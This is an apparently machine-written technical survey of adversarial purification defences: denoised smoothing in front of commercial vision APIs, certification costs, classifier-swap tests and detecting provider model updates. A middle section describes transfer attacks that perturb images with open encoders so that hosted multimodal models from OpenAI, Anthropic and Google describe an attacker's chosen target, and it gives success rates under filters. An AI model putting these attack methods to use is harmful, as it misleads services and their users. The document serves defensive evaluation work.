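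Surrogates look better on larger images. When the surrogate and target were both ResNets on the full ImageNet, the surrogate kept 93% of the fitted gain at radius 0.5. On the ten-class subset, ZO-AE-DS kept at most 63% and DeepZero at most 90%. These two figures are upper limits because they assume zero accuracy without a denoiser. The actual accuracy is unknown, and any value above zero would lower them. The 3-point difference between the surrogate and DeepZero is weak evidence for surrogates, because the figures come from different classification tasks and the surrogates closely resembled their targets.

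Nobody has yet published a proper test of the two methods. Such a test would use the same hidden classifier, denoiser and noise level for both, include a denoiser trained only with MSE, and fix the number of queries in advance. It would also need surrogates from a different family than the target, because queries should have the greatest advantage there.

Until then, a surrogate is usually more practical, because public surrogates require no queries during training, whereas the published query methods need roughly a billion or more. Training with queries makes sense mainly when no public model resembles the classifier and the defender can run it locally but can't see inside it, as with a sealed program from a vendor.

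The two methods could also be combined, though none of the denoiser papers has tried it. Liu and colleagues recommend combining estimated gradients with true ones when some gradient information is easy to get, and a surrogate provides it. A defender could compute the gradient through the surrogate, move the denoised image a small step in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss, and query the hidden classifier to check whether its loss also falls. This takes two queries per image instead of 193. The check would reject changes that help only the surrogate, but it would not find improvements that the surrogate misses.

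## Putting a denoiser in front of a commercial vision API

Denoised smoothing sends a commercial service one query for every noisy copy of an image, even when training the denoiser requires no queries. The number of copies a defender can pay for therefore limits the protection.

*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) reported that an attacker could easily deceive Google's service without knowing how it worked. It suggested filtering noise from the inputs, which would leave Google's own algorithms unchanged. Three years later, Salman and colleagues tested a filter with a proof of robustness.

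### The 2020 test on four services

*Black-box Smoothing* (2020), the first version of Salman and colleagues' paper, covers Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. Each service returned a list of labels ranked by confidence. To turn this into a classifier, Salman and colleagues used only the label with the highest score. When AWS gave several labels the same top score, they took the first one listed.

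The experiment used 100 random images from the ImageNet validation set, with 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25. It compared three set-ups on every service: no denoiser, a DnCNN denoiser trained with MSE, and DnCNN denoisers fine-tuned through a ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 surrogate.

Both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than no denoiser on all four services. The fine-tuned denoisers were generally the best, although their training used no signal from the services. Salman and colleagues plotted a curve for each service without listing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gains. They also released their certification logs, so anyone can recompute the curves without paying for new queries.

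The test has some weaknesses. With 100 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The curve for the fine-tuned denoiser shows the best of three, which favours it slightly over the single MSE denoiser. The test images also came from the same collection as the images used to train the denoisers and surrogates, an advantage that a customer with warehouse or medical pictures wouldn't have.

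### What counted as a correct label

Commercial services use their own labels. A photograph labeled "African elephant" in ImageNet might come back as "elephant", "mammal" or "wildlife". Microsoft's *certify api*, the released script for the test, avoids translating between the two sets of labels. It sends the original image to the service once, without noise or denoising, and treats the top label as the true class. The smoothed prediction counts as correct only if it matches that label exactly, and an abstention counts as a failure.

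Certified accuracy in this test therefore measures whether a service gives an image the same label with and without noise. If it calls an elephant a boat both times, the image counts as correct. The results can't be compared with the 31% that a surrogate-trained denoiser reached with ResNet-50 at radius 0.5, because that figure used ImageNet's labels. They also don't allow a fair ranking of the four services, because a service that labels most wildlife photographs "animal" will be consistent more easily than one that tries to name the species.

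Detailed vocabularies can also split the vote. Suppose the API labels 60 of 100 copies "elephant", 30 "mammal" and 10 "rock". At an error rate of 0.001, a label needs at least 66 of 100 votes for a certificate, so the procedure abstains. A defender who only needs to know whether the picture shows an animal could translate every label into "animal" or "other" before counting. The vote would then be 90 to 10, enough for a radius of 0.19. The certificate would cover the service and the translation table together. The defender has to fix the table before seeing the votes, because choosing the groups afterward would make the error rate meaningless.

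### How the number of copies caps the radius

Even if all n copies get the same label, the true probability of that label may be slightly below 1. If it is p, then n unanimous votes occur with probability pⁿ. The lower confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability equals the error rate α, so p = α^(1/n). Setting the runner-up's probability to 1 − p in the radius formula gives the largest radius that n copies can certify:

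R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001 and 100 copies, the bound is 0.933 and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5, so the cap at σ = 0.25 is 0.375. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples and for an image on which only 90% of the copies agree.

| Copies counted | Radius with unanimous votes | Radius with 90% agreement | Share of votes needed to avoid abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 66% |
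| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 51.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 50.5% |

At this error rate, the 2020 test could not have certified any image at radius 0.5, however good the denoiser was. Salman and colleagues used 100 copies because of their budget. A further test on Azure with 1,000 copies confirmed that more copies give larger radii.

Extra copies help most when the service gives nearly all of them the same label. If the labels are unanimous, going from 100 to 10,000 copies more than doubles the radius. With 90% agreement the gain is smaller, and three quarters of it comes from going from 100 to 1,000 copies. More copies can't make up for a denoiser whose outputs the service labels inconsistently. Doubling σ would double the cap on the radius at no extra cost, but surrogate-trained denoisers performed poorly with heavier noise on CIFAR-10.

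### What a certified prediction costs

The script picks a candidate label with a small batch of copies, then measures the label's support with a separate, larger batch, so that the same votes aren't used for both. The example command in *Certify online Vision API* (hadisalman, 2020), lead author Hadi Salman's notes on the code, uses 20 copies for the first batch and 100 for the second. The script's defaults are 100 and 1,000.

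The cost is the number of calls multiplied by the provider's price. The next table uses invented figures: a price of $1 per 1,000 calls and a limit of 10 calls per second. A defender can scale both columns to a provider's current terms.

| Prediction | Calls | Cost at $1 per 1,000 | Time at 10 calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no protection | 1 | $0.001 | 0.1 seconds |
| Certified, 100 copies | 120 | $0.12 | 12 seconds |
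| Certified, 1,000 copies | 1,100 | $1.10 | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Certified, 10,000 copies | 10,100 | $10.10 | 17 minutes |

Salman and colleagues compared five options (no denoiser, one MSE denoiser and three fine-tuned ones) on 100 images and four services. At 120 calls per certificate, the comparison comes to 240,000 calls. With 10,000 copies, the total would have been 20.2 million.

Training through the API would cost far more. At the same invented price, the 5.8 billion queries that ZO-AE-DS needs on CIFAR-10 would cost $5.8 million, enough to pay for more than five million certified predictions with 1,000 copies each. DeepZero's 0.9 billion queries would cost $900,000. Collecting five million labels to extract a surrogate would cost $5,000.

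The format of the answers also causes two problems for query training that voting avoids. If a ranked list doesn't include the target label, which can happen, the stability loss can't be computed. The loss also assumes that scores are probabilities of mutually exclusive classes, and the ties at the top of AWS's lists suggest that its scores were not.

A defender can save money by using the first batch to decide whether certification is worthwhile. If the labels for 20 copies vary widely, the second batch will probably end in an abstention or a tiny radius. This doesn't affect the error rate, because the two batches are independent. But adding copies to the second batch until the radius looks large enough raises the error rate, because each extra check is another chance to get a large radius by luck.

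Before building on a service, a defender should check its current documentation for how it bills each image, how many calls per second it accepts, and whether customers can stay on a fixed model version. The terms must also allow thousands of near-identical requests and, for query training or extraction, allow the customer to train a model on the answers.

Salman and colleagues suggest that providers could put a denoiser in front of their own APIs and sell a robust version. Providers would be better placed to do this than customers because they pay only for the computing, control when the model changes, and can train the denoiser with exact gradients.

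### What the certificate assumes about the service

The certificate holds only if the service behaves like one fixed function, possibly with some randomness.

Randomness in the API's answers is harmless if it is independent from call to call. Suppose a service returns "elephant" for a given denoised image only 95% of the time. Smoothing averages such probabilities over all the noisy copies, and the theorem applies to that average, so the randomness needs no separate correction. The same is true if the provider sends each call at random to one of two model versions, as long as the proportions stay the same.

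The confidence bound assumes that calls are independent. If a service recognises near-identical requests and reuses an earlier answer, 1,000 votes may contain only as much information as a few dozen, and the calculated radius would be too large. A service that changes its behaviour after a burst of similar requests would also break the assumption.

A new model voids the old certificates, even if it is more accurate. A change in the middle of a run is harder to notice. Suppose the old model labels 98% of 5,000 noisy copies "elephant", and the new model labels 60% of the next 5,000 "elephant". The pooled share is 79%, which gives a certified radius of about 0.19. But the new model will answer all later requests, and its true radius is only 0.06. Larger samples take longer to collect, so the model is more likely to change during the run.

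A fixed model version is the best protection. Without one, a defender can send the same reference images before and after each run and discard the votes if the answers differ. Matching answers don't prove that the model stayed the same, since two models may agree on every reference image and still disagree on the customer's picture.

The proof holds regardless of what happens to the image after the defender adds the noise. Saving the denoised copy as a file rounds its pixel values, and the service may compress or resize it, but these steps are all part of the function whose outputs are counted in the vote. If the defender resizes the image before adding the noise, however, the certified radius applies to the resized image. For example, shrinking a photograph by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces a perturbation of length 1.5 to at most 0.375. A certified radius of 0.375 on the small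 image therefore covers perturbations of length up to 1.5 on the original, though these are spread over 16 times as many pixels.

The error rate applies to each image separately. A company that certifies 100,000 images a day at α = 0.001 should allow for up to 100 overstated radii a day.

### Purifiers in front of hosted multimodal models

Many models that companies now offer through APIs take an image and a written prompt and answer in text. Most tests of purifiers on these hosted multimodal models come from papers that introduce attacks and include defences to show that the attacks still work against them.

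These attacks usually start with a source image and a target image. The attacker perturbs the source until several open image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) represent it much like the target. The attacker then sends the perturbed image to the hosted model, hoping for a description of the target. The attacker doesn't need access to the hosted model while perturbing the image, because the open encoders serve as surrogates.

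*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) has the broadest comparison of defences. It covers six hosted models, two each from Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the limit in most of the CIFAR tests. Each model described the attacked image and the target in at most 25 words. A language model then scored how similar the two descriptions were, and an attack succeeded if the score was at least 0.5. The table gives the average success rates of three attacks, with 100 image pairs per model.

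| Filter in front of the models | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a learned purifier | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

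DISCO was the best filter, or tied for best, against all three attacks, so a purifier designed for classifiers gives hosted multimodal models some protection. It stopped about half of the M-Attack-v2 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but less than a third of those from IAU-FOA, the newest attack. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and needs no training, did almost as well.

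This is much weaker than DISCO's results with classifiers, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was often above 85%. The larger budget probably explains part of the difference, and the form of the perturbation may explain more. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that successful perturbations of this kind show clearer shapes from the target image. DISCO repairs local detail and may leave such shapes in place because they look like ordinary image content.

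The same paper tested DiffPure against an attack called M-Attack-V2 at two noise settings. The first row comes from a separate experiment without a filter in the same paper.

| Filter | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG compression | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, t = 75 | 7% | 6% | 8% |

The stronger setting stops nearly all the attacks. The paper describes it as close to regenerating the image. That would make the result less useful, because a purifier that redraws the picture also removes things the user wants described. But if t counts steps out of the usual 1,000, 75 is only half the value that Nie and colleagues used for ImageNet. The table gives no results for clean images, which could show whether the stronger setting removes this content.

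Newer models also need protection. Without a filter, the same attack, tested on 1,000 image pairs, succeeded in 53% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, 88% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% against Grok 4.7. The DiffPure test covered only the three older models, so it doesn't show whether purification would help the newer ones as much.

Results for simple filters vary so much that one test doesn't reliably predict another. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), an attack on GPT-5 still succeeded on at least 90% of 50 images after JPEG compression, 64% after median filtering and 56% after pixel averaging. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), however, a light Gaussian blur reduced the success rates of two attacks on GPT-5.4 to single digits. The effect also depends on the model. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source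 MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) reports that one attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 75% of cases after JPEG compression and 72% after a Gaussian filter, while its success rates on Claude 3.5 with the same filters were 14% and 3%.

All these percentages measure how often the attacker got the intended description. They don't measure robust accuracy, because the model may still describe the original image incorrectly when an attack fails.

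### What purification costs a multimodal model

Lin and colleagues measured how a purifier affects accuracy on clean inputs, though they used an open model that they ran themselves, Qwen3-VL-8B. On questions about text in photographs, a diffusion purifier called DC lowered accuracy by 35.7 points when it first shrank each image to the 256 by 256 pixels its diffusion model expects. When they cut the image into overlapping tiles and purified each at full resolution, accuracy fell by only 4.0 points. On web-shop pages, where the model chose between product photographs, accuracy fell by 16.5 points with shrinking and 3.0 with tiling. Diffusion purifiers built for classifiers usually shrink the image, so a defender who uses one with a multimodal model without changing this step may lose more accuracy to the purifier than to attacks.

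The 4.0-point loss also depends on voting. The purifier is random, so different purified copies of an image sometimes lead to different answers. The average loss was 10.8 points with a single purified copy, and taking the most common answer from 20 copies reduced it to 4.0. For a hosted model, that means paying for 20 answers to each question. On the web-shop pages, Lin and colleagues instead averaged the model's internal scores over four copies, which isn't possible with a service that returns only text.

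Certifying a multimodal model also requires deciding which answers count as the same, since two correct descriptions rarely use the same words. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a separate classifier to compare the answers and derive a certified radius on the assumption that the classifier's error rate is bounded. They also report that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can be used with minimal loss. The first table in this section suggests that the loss depends on how decisive the vote is. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers the radius from 0.32 to 0.28 for an image with 90% agreement, but from 0.95 to 0.62 for a unanimous one.

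Even 1,000 copies require 1,000 generated answers for one image. A defender can keep the answers short and easy to count by asking the model to choose one word from a fixed list. The model then acts as a classifier again, so the original certificate can be used.

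## Replacing the classifier behind an existing denoiser

A defender may fit a purifier to one classifier and later replace that classifier with a newer or cheaper one. They usually control both classifiers, so they could refit the purifier. Whether refitting is worthwhile depends on how well the old purifier protects the new classifier.

### The guided denoiser

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues first tested a denoiser trained on pixel differences alone and found that it did not improve classification accuracy. Against attacks that changed pixel values by up to 16 brightness levels, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier behind it, Inception-v3, labelled only 13.8% of the images correctly, compared with 14.4% without a denoiser. The remaining perturbation grew from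 layer to layer inside the network, and near the output it was almost as large as if the denoiser had removed nothing.

They therefore moved the comparison from the pixels to the inside of the classifier:

L = ‖f_l(D(x_a)) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here x_a is the attacked image, x is the clean one, and f_l is the output of layer l of the frozen classifier. Layer l was either the last convolutional layer, which describes the image's features, or the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. Neither version needs human labels. The purifier guided by the logits raised accuracy in the same test to 69.2%.

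One test of reuse put the denoiser guided by Inception-v3 in front of a ResNet and compared it with one guided by the ResNet itself. The attacks were computed on Inception-v3 or on Inception-v4, which was not used in training.

| Attacked network | Budget | ResNet alone | Purifier guided by Inception-v3 | Purifier guided by ResNet | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | none | 78.5% | 77.4% | 78.4% | not applicable |
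| Inception-v3 | 4/255 | 63.3% | 75.8% | 76.1% | 98% |
| Inception-v3 | 16/255 | 38.4% | 71.7% | 72.9% | 97% |
| Inception-v4 | 4/255 | 67.8% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 95% |
| Inception-v4 | 16/255 | 48.6% | 72.7% | 74.6% | 93% |

The transferred purifier keeps nearly all the gain and lowers clean accuracy by one point more than the fitted one does. But the test was easy. Nobody attacked the ResNet directly, so it still labelled many attacked images correctly without the purifier. The training images also included attacks on a ResNet-50, so the purifier had already learned to remove perturbations aimed at a similar network. The attackers also did not know about the purifier, and others later broke this defence with attacks that accounted for it.

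A new classifier may also have new classes. Liao and colleagues trained a purifier on images from 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, with Inception-v3 as the classifier throughout. The purifier raised accuracy under 16/255 attacks from 15.3% to 65.7% when the attacks were crafted against Inception-v3, and from 41.7% to 72.2% when they were crafted against Inception-v4. A purifier trained on all the classes reached 69.2% and 72.2%, respectively, on a different set of images. A purifier therefore seems to work almost as well on new categories of everyday photographs, though no test changed the classes and the classifier together.

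The guided purifier's output differs from the clean image by more than the attacked image does. Liao and colleagues conclude that the purifier, which they call an "anti-adversarial transformer", adds helpful perturbations of its own as well as removing the attack. These perturbations evidently helped the ResNet too, but the loss doesn't require them to help every classifier. Liao and colleagues trained a separate purifier for each of the four classifiers in their winning entry to a 2017 defence competition.

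### AMRM-Pure under a stronger attack

*AMRM-Pure* reports a swap test against attackers who know about the purifier. Like MAEP, the method uses a model that rebuilds hidden parts of an image. An adversarial perturbation confuses the model about which parts belong together, so its reconstruction gets worse. The purifier changes the image in small steps that reduce the reconstruction error:

x ← x − λ · sign(∇L_rec(x))

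L_rec is the reconstruction error, λ is the step size, and a limit on the total change keeps the result close to the input. This is the usual procedure for attacking an image, used here to defend it. This basic version involves no classifier, so it isn't fitted to a particular one.

A second version does depend on the classifier. The developers attack the purifier and a frozen classifier together, then adjust the purifier's weights so that the classifier labels the attacked images correctly. They trained the purifier with a Wide-ResNet-28-10, then replaced that classifier with a Wide-ResNet-70-16, a much larger network of the same type, or with a ResNet-50. They tried both MAE (a masked autoencoder) and MaskDiT (a masked diffusion model) as the reconstruction model.

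The attack took 200 gradient steps through the purifier and the classifier. Because the purifier is random, each step averaged the gradient over 20 runs. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for l∞ attacks and 1 for l2 attacks. The tests used 512 images and averaged the results over five random seeds.

| Purifier | Wide-ResNet-70-16, l∞ | Wide-ResNet-70-16, l2 | ResNet-50, l∞ | ResNet-50, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
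| DiffPure, not fitted to any classifier | 42.20% | 60.80% | 38.02% | 54.74% |
| MAE version, fitted to Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 44.27% | 62.42% | 43.72% | 60.08% |
| MaskDiT version, fitted to Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 58.37% | 68.55% | 54.22% | 67.15% |

The MaskDiT version scored 62.13% under l∞ attacks and 73.57% under l2 attacks with the classifier it was fitted to. Moving it to the larger Wide-ResNet lowered its l∞ score by about 4 points, and moving it to the ResNet-50 lowered that score by about 8. It still beat DiffPure in every column.

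The paper concludes that the purifiers transfer well without retraining, but the table doesn't include a purifier fitted to the new classifier for comparison. A separate table lists the MaskDiT version with Wide-ResNet-70-16 at 63.94% under l∞ attacks. The paper doesn't say which classifier guided that purifier, but the score differs from the transferred one, so it was presumably fitted to the larger network. If so, the retained gain is 91%, assuming the undefended accuracy is zero. Under l2 attacks, the retained gain could be anywhere from 91% to 99%, because the paper gives three different scores for this purifier with Wide-ResNet-70-16: 75.50%, 73.57% and 69.57%.

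There is no result for a denoiser fitted to the ResNet-50. DiffPure, which was fitted to neither classifier, also did about 4 points worse with the ResNet-50 than with the Wide-ResNet-70-16, so part of the 8-point drop may come from the ResNet-50 being harder to protect.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, who developed this attack protocol, ran a swap test with a fitted purifier for comparison. Li and colleagues argue that the noise DiffPure adds still leaves a difference between clean and attacked images, and they fine-tune the diffusion model to remove it. During training, they add a perturbation ε_a to the clean image, add Gaussian noise to get x_t, and give the network

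x_t − k_t · ε_a

The factor k_t is 0 at the noisiest step and rises to 1 at the last step. The network therefore starts from an image that still contains the whole perturbation and learns to turn it into the clean image step by step.

They compute ε_a by attacking a frozen classifier through the purifier's output, which ties the purifier to that classifier. On CIFAR-10, the purifier averaged 53.5% over three types of attack, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure. It averaged only 50.1% when they computed the perturbations without the classifier, so most of the improvement depended on the classifier.

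Li and colleagues then tested a purifier fitted to Wide-ResNet-70-16 with two other classifiers. With Wide-ResNet-28-10, it reached 45.1% under l∞ attacks, compared with 45.3% for a purifier fitted to that network. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of through convolutions, it reached 28.9%, compared with 30.9% for a fitted purifier and 25.0% for DiffPure. Results in their main experiment varied by about 2 points between runs, so the 2-point loss on the transformer is plausible but not certain.

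Transformers look much worse in Lei, Yam and colleagues' *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024). Their purifier cleans an image in a single pass of a diffusion model, guided by a map of the image's edges. They trained it with attacks on a ResNet-50, then tested it on six ImageNet classifiers against an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

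| Classifier | DiffPure | One-pass purifier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (used in training) | 53.8% | 59.0% | 5.2 points |
| ResNet-152 | 49.4% | 56.5% | 7.1 points |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 52.2% | 57.9% | 5.7 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 42.9% | 49.1% | 6.2 points |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 45.1% | 53.9% | 8.8 points |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 16.6% | 34.1% | 17.5 points |

The one-pass purifier's accuracy falls from 59.0% with the training classifier to 34.1% with ViT-B/16. This drop alone doesn't show that the transfer failed, because DiffPure, which was not fitted to any of these classifiers, falls even further. Its advantage over DiffPure is largest on ViT-B/16. The transformer seems hard to protect with either purifier, and without a purifier fitted to it, we can't tell how much of the drop came from swapping the classifier. The advantages are only a rough guide because the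 two purifiers added different amounts of noise.

Lei, Yam and colleagues also applied the purifier to three face-recognition networks without retraining it on faces. It stopped 84.9% to 97.8% of attempts to make one person's photograph match another's. Most of this protection did not come from the training against ResNet-50, since the same system stopped 82.8% to 97.8% without it. The test counted a success whenever the false match failed, even if the network no longer recognised the right person.

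Other fitted purifiers haven't been tested this way. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) fine-tunes a purifier by adding a frozen classifier's error on attacked images to the purifier's original loss. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.57% to 72.85% with a Wide-ResNet-28-10. The paper reports results for several classifiers but doesn't test a purifier tuned for one classifier on another, so it is unknown how much of the 13-point gain would remain after a swap. None of the swap tests above included a CLIP-type model, which labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions.

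### What can break a swap

The simplest failures come from mismatched preprocessing, not from a lack of robustness. Classifiers need images of a particular size and pixel scale. Preprocessing for many ImageNet networks subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by its standard deviation, while Inception networks usually take values from −1 to 1. A red value of 0.8 becomes about 1.38 with the usual ImageNet scaling and 0.6 with Inception scaling. If the old scaling step stays in place after a swap, the new classifier receives an image with the wrong contrast. The purifier should therefore output pixel values from 0 to 1, and each classifier should have its own scaling step after it.

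Resizing the image for a new network can also undo the purification. If the purifier adds fine patterns that help the classifier, shrinking the image may blur them. None of the swap tests measured this effect separately.

A mismatch in training data is harder to fix. DiffPure lost about 20 points to one between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Chen and Lu point out that a well-trained diffusion model often isn't available for a new kind of image, and training one is expensive, especially for a small or varied dataset. This isn't a problem if the new classifier handles the same images as the old one, but it may be if the classifier was bought for a new product line or a different camera.

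The risk specific to fitted purifiers is that they may add patterns that help only the classifier they were trained with. Like Liao and colleagues, *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* reports that its purifier adds information that improves classification. A different network may not benefit from these additions, or may perform badly with them, as VGG-16 did with a denoising network trained through ResNet-18 without an image loss.

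### A swap test

These experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose at least 500 images, the attack and its budget in advance, and use the same images for every run.
2. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on clean images with and without the old purifier. If the purifier costs much more accuracy than it did with the old classifier, check the image size and scaling before going further.
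3. Measure accuracy under attack for four set-ups: the new classifier alone, with an unfitted purifier, with the transferred purifier, and with a purifier fitted to the new classifier. The unfitted purifier is the same model before any classifier influenced it.
4. Compute new attacks for each set-up, using gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. Attacks made for the old classifier would make almost any replacement look robust.
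5. Calculate the retained gain. Also calculate how much of the benefit of fitting survived: (transferred − unfitted) / (fitted − unfitted).
6. Refit the purifier if the retained gain is below 90%, or if the fitted purifier is better by at least 5 points under attack or 2 points on clean images. If the transferred purifier is no better than the unfitted one, use the unfitted one in the meantime.

The thresholds in step 6 are suggestions that a defender should adjust to how serious an error would be. The next table applies the calculation to published l∞ results. Li and colleagues measured 0% for an undefended Wide-ResNet-70-16, and the retained gains are calculated on the assumption that their other two classifiers would also score 0% undefended.

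| Purifier and swap | Unfitted | Transferred | Fitted | Retained gain | Surviving benefit of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM, Wide-ResNet-70-16 to Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 42.4% | 45.1% | 45.3% | almost 100% | 93% |
| ADBM, Wide-ResNet-70-16 to vision transformer | 25.0% | 28.9% | 30.9% | 94% | 66% |
| MAE version, Wide-ResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | 42.21% | 44.27% | 47.92% | 92% | 36% |
| MaskDiT version, Wide-ResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | 52.07% | 58.37% | 63.94% | 91% | 53% |

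All four retained gains are above 90%, but mostly because the unfitted purifier already provides most of the protection. The losses are much larger in the last column, which covers only the part of the protection that came from the classifier. Its percentages are imprecise, since some rest on differences of 2 or 3 points. By the suggested thresholds, only the MaskDiT version needs refitting, because a fitted purifier would be 5.6 points better. The guided denoiser's largest shortfall under attack was 1.9 points, so it would pass too, though only against the weak attacks that Liao and colleagues used.

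Using the same images for every run makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a fitted purifier and a transferred one each protect about 60% of 512 images. If the defender tested them on separate sets of images, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 6 points. On the same images, only those where the two purifiers disagree affect the difference. If only the fitted purifier succeeds on 50 images and only the transferred one succeeds on 20, the difference is 5.9 points with a margin of about 3, which is enough to justify refitting.

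This test is useful when one result can guide many swaps, since a defender who has trained a fitted purifier for a single classifier might as well use it. An owner of 30 similar classifiers could fit a purifier to two or three of them and reuse the old one for the rest if the shortfall is small. For a single swap, it makes more sense to start with the other three set-ups and fit a new purifier only if the transferred one performs poorly. Fitting does not always require much training either, as ADBM needs about a tenth of the training steps that the original diffusion model took.

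When the new classifier is available only through an API, fitting a purifier to it is rarely practical, so the defender usually can't calculate the retained gain. The defender can still compare the transferred purifier with the unfitted one, using attacks that need only queries.

### When the provider changes the model

A hosted classifier can change without the customer replacing anything. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) sent the same labelled speech, text and facial-expression data to commercial services in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than 1 point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset, and some services got worse.

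*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) extended the measurements to 2022 and added services that list the objects in a photograph. These services are the closest match to the vision APIs that Salman and colleagues protected. Between October 2020 and February 2022, accuracy on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, rose by about 1 point for Google and 10 for Microsoft, and fell by more than 20 for a smaller provider, Everypixel. Google's accuracy fell by 1 point on one of the other two photograph datasets and rose by 3.7 on the other. Services that recognise facial expressions hardly changed over a similar period.

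Accuracy can stay the same when a service changes, because an update may correct some errors and introduce others, so HAPI also reports prediction overlap, the share of inputs that get the same answer on both dates. On one dataset, about 3% of the answers from Microsoft's facial-expression service changed while its accuracy stayed the same. For Everypixel on COCO, the overlap was below 30%. This figure probably overstates the problem for a defender who uses only the top label, because a list of objects can change below its first entry.

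HAPI's other measure, confidence movement, is the average change in the confidence score among inputs whose answer did not change. In one speech test, the confidence of Microsoft's service rose by 31.7 points in a year while its accuracy fell by 1.5. Such a shift would not affect voting on top labels, but it would matter to a defender who trains a denoiser on the service's scores.

These measurements are more than four years old, so they show how much a service can change but not how often current services change. A defender can check whether their own service has changed by rerunning a fixed set of test images.

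### Test images that reveal a change

The set should contain the kinds of images the defender sends to the service, not just ordinary photographs. It should include purified images, some made from attacked originals, and, for denoised smoothing, some noisy copies that have been denoised. The defender should create these files once and store them, because denoisers are often random and rerunning the denoiser before each check would change the answers even if the service had stayed the same.

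The number of images needed depends on how small a change the defender wants to notice. If an update changes a share s of the answers, the chance that m randomly chosen images all keep their old labels is (1 − s)^m. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one new label, the defender needs about 100 images for a 3% change and 300 for a 1% change. HAPI lists Google's 2022 price for image labelling as $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, checking 300 images every day would cost about $164 a year.

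Some services give different answers to the same image even when the model hasn't changed. The defender should therefore send the whole set twice in quick succession at the start and count the differences. If about 1% of the answers differ, a later check of 300 images will show about three changes by chance. Eight or more would occur by chance in only about 1% of checks, so eight would be a reasonable alarm level. The service may also reuse stored answers for identical files, which would hide an update. Changing one unimportant pixel by one brightness level before each check should avoid this in most cases.

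Difficult images reveal more than easy ones, because a small change to the model is more likely to alter their labels. Chen, Cai and colleagues use this idea in MASA, a method for estimating how a service's errors have changed with as few queries as possible. It groups labelled images by their true class and difficulty, and sends more queries from groups where the answers vary. The ideal number of queries for a group is proportional to p · σ, where p is the group's share of all images and

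σ² = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of each answer)

Suppose half the images are easy, with 99% of them getting the same answer, and the other half are hard, with answers split 60 to 40. σ is 0.14 for the easy group and 0.69 for the hard one, so about 83% of the queries should go to the hard images. These values aren't known in advance, so the method updates its estimates after each answer. Chen, Cai and colleagues report that it needed up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling for the same precision. A defender who only wants an alarm can fill most of the set with images on which the vote was close. The share of changed labels will then overstate the effect on ordinary traffic, unless the defender weights each group by its share of that traffic, as MASA does.

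After an alarm, the defender should treat the service as a new classifier and repeat as much of the swap test as their access allows. They can use the stored attacked images to check whether the purifier still works against old attacks on the updated model, but not whether the update has made new attacks easier. They should therefore also test an important service with new attacks from time to time, even if the labels never change.

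## Testing a shared denoiser against attackers who know about it

DISCO, MAEP and the guided denoiser got their high scores against attackers who did not know a purifier was in place. Better-informed attackers do much more damage, and the amount depends on which parts of the system they have access to.

### Three levels of knowledge

An unaware attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier f alone. A partly informed attacker has the denoiser D but not f, so they compute the perturbation against D followed by a stand-in classifier s. A fully informed attacker has both D and f and attacks the system exactly as the defender runs it.

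| Attacker | System attacked | Deployment it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | f(x + δ) | A public classifier behind a secret purifier |
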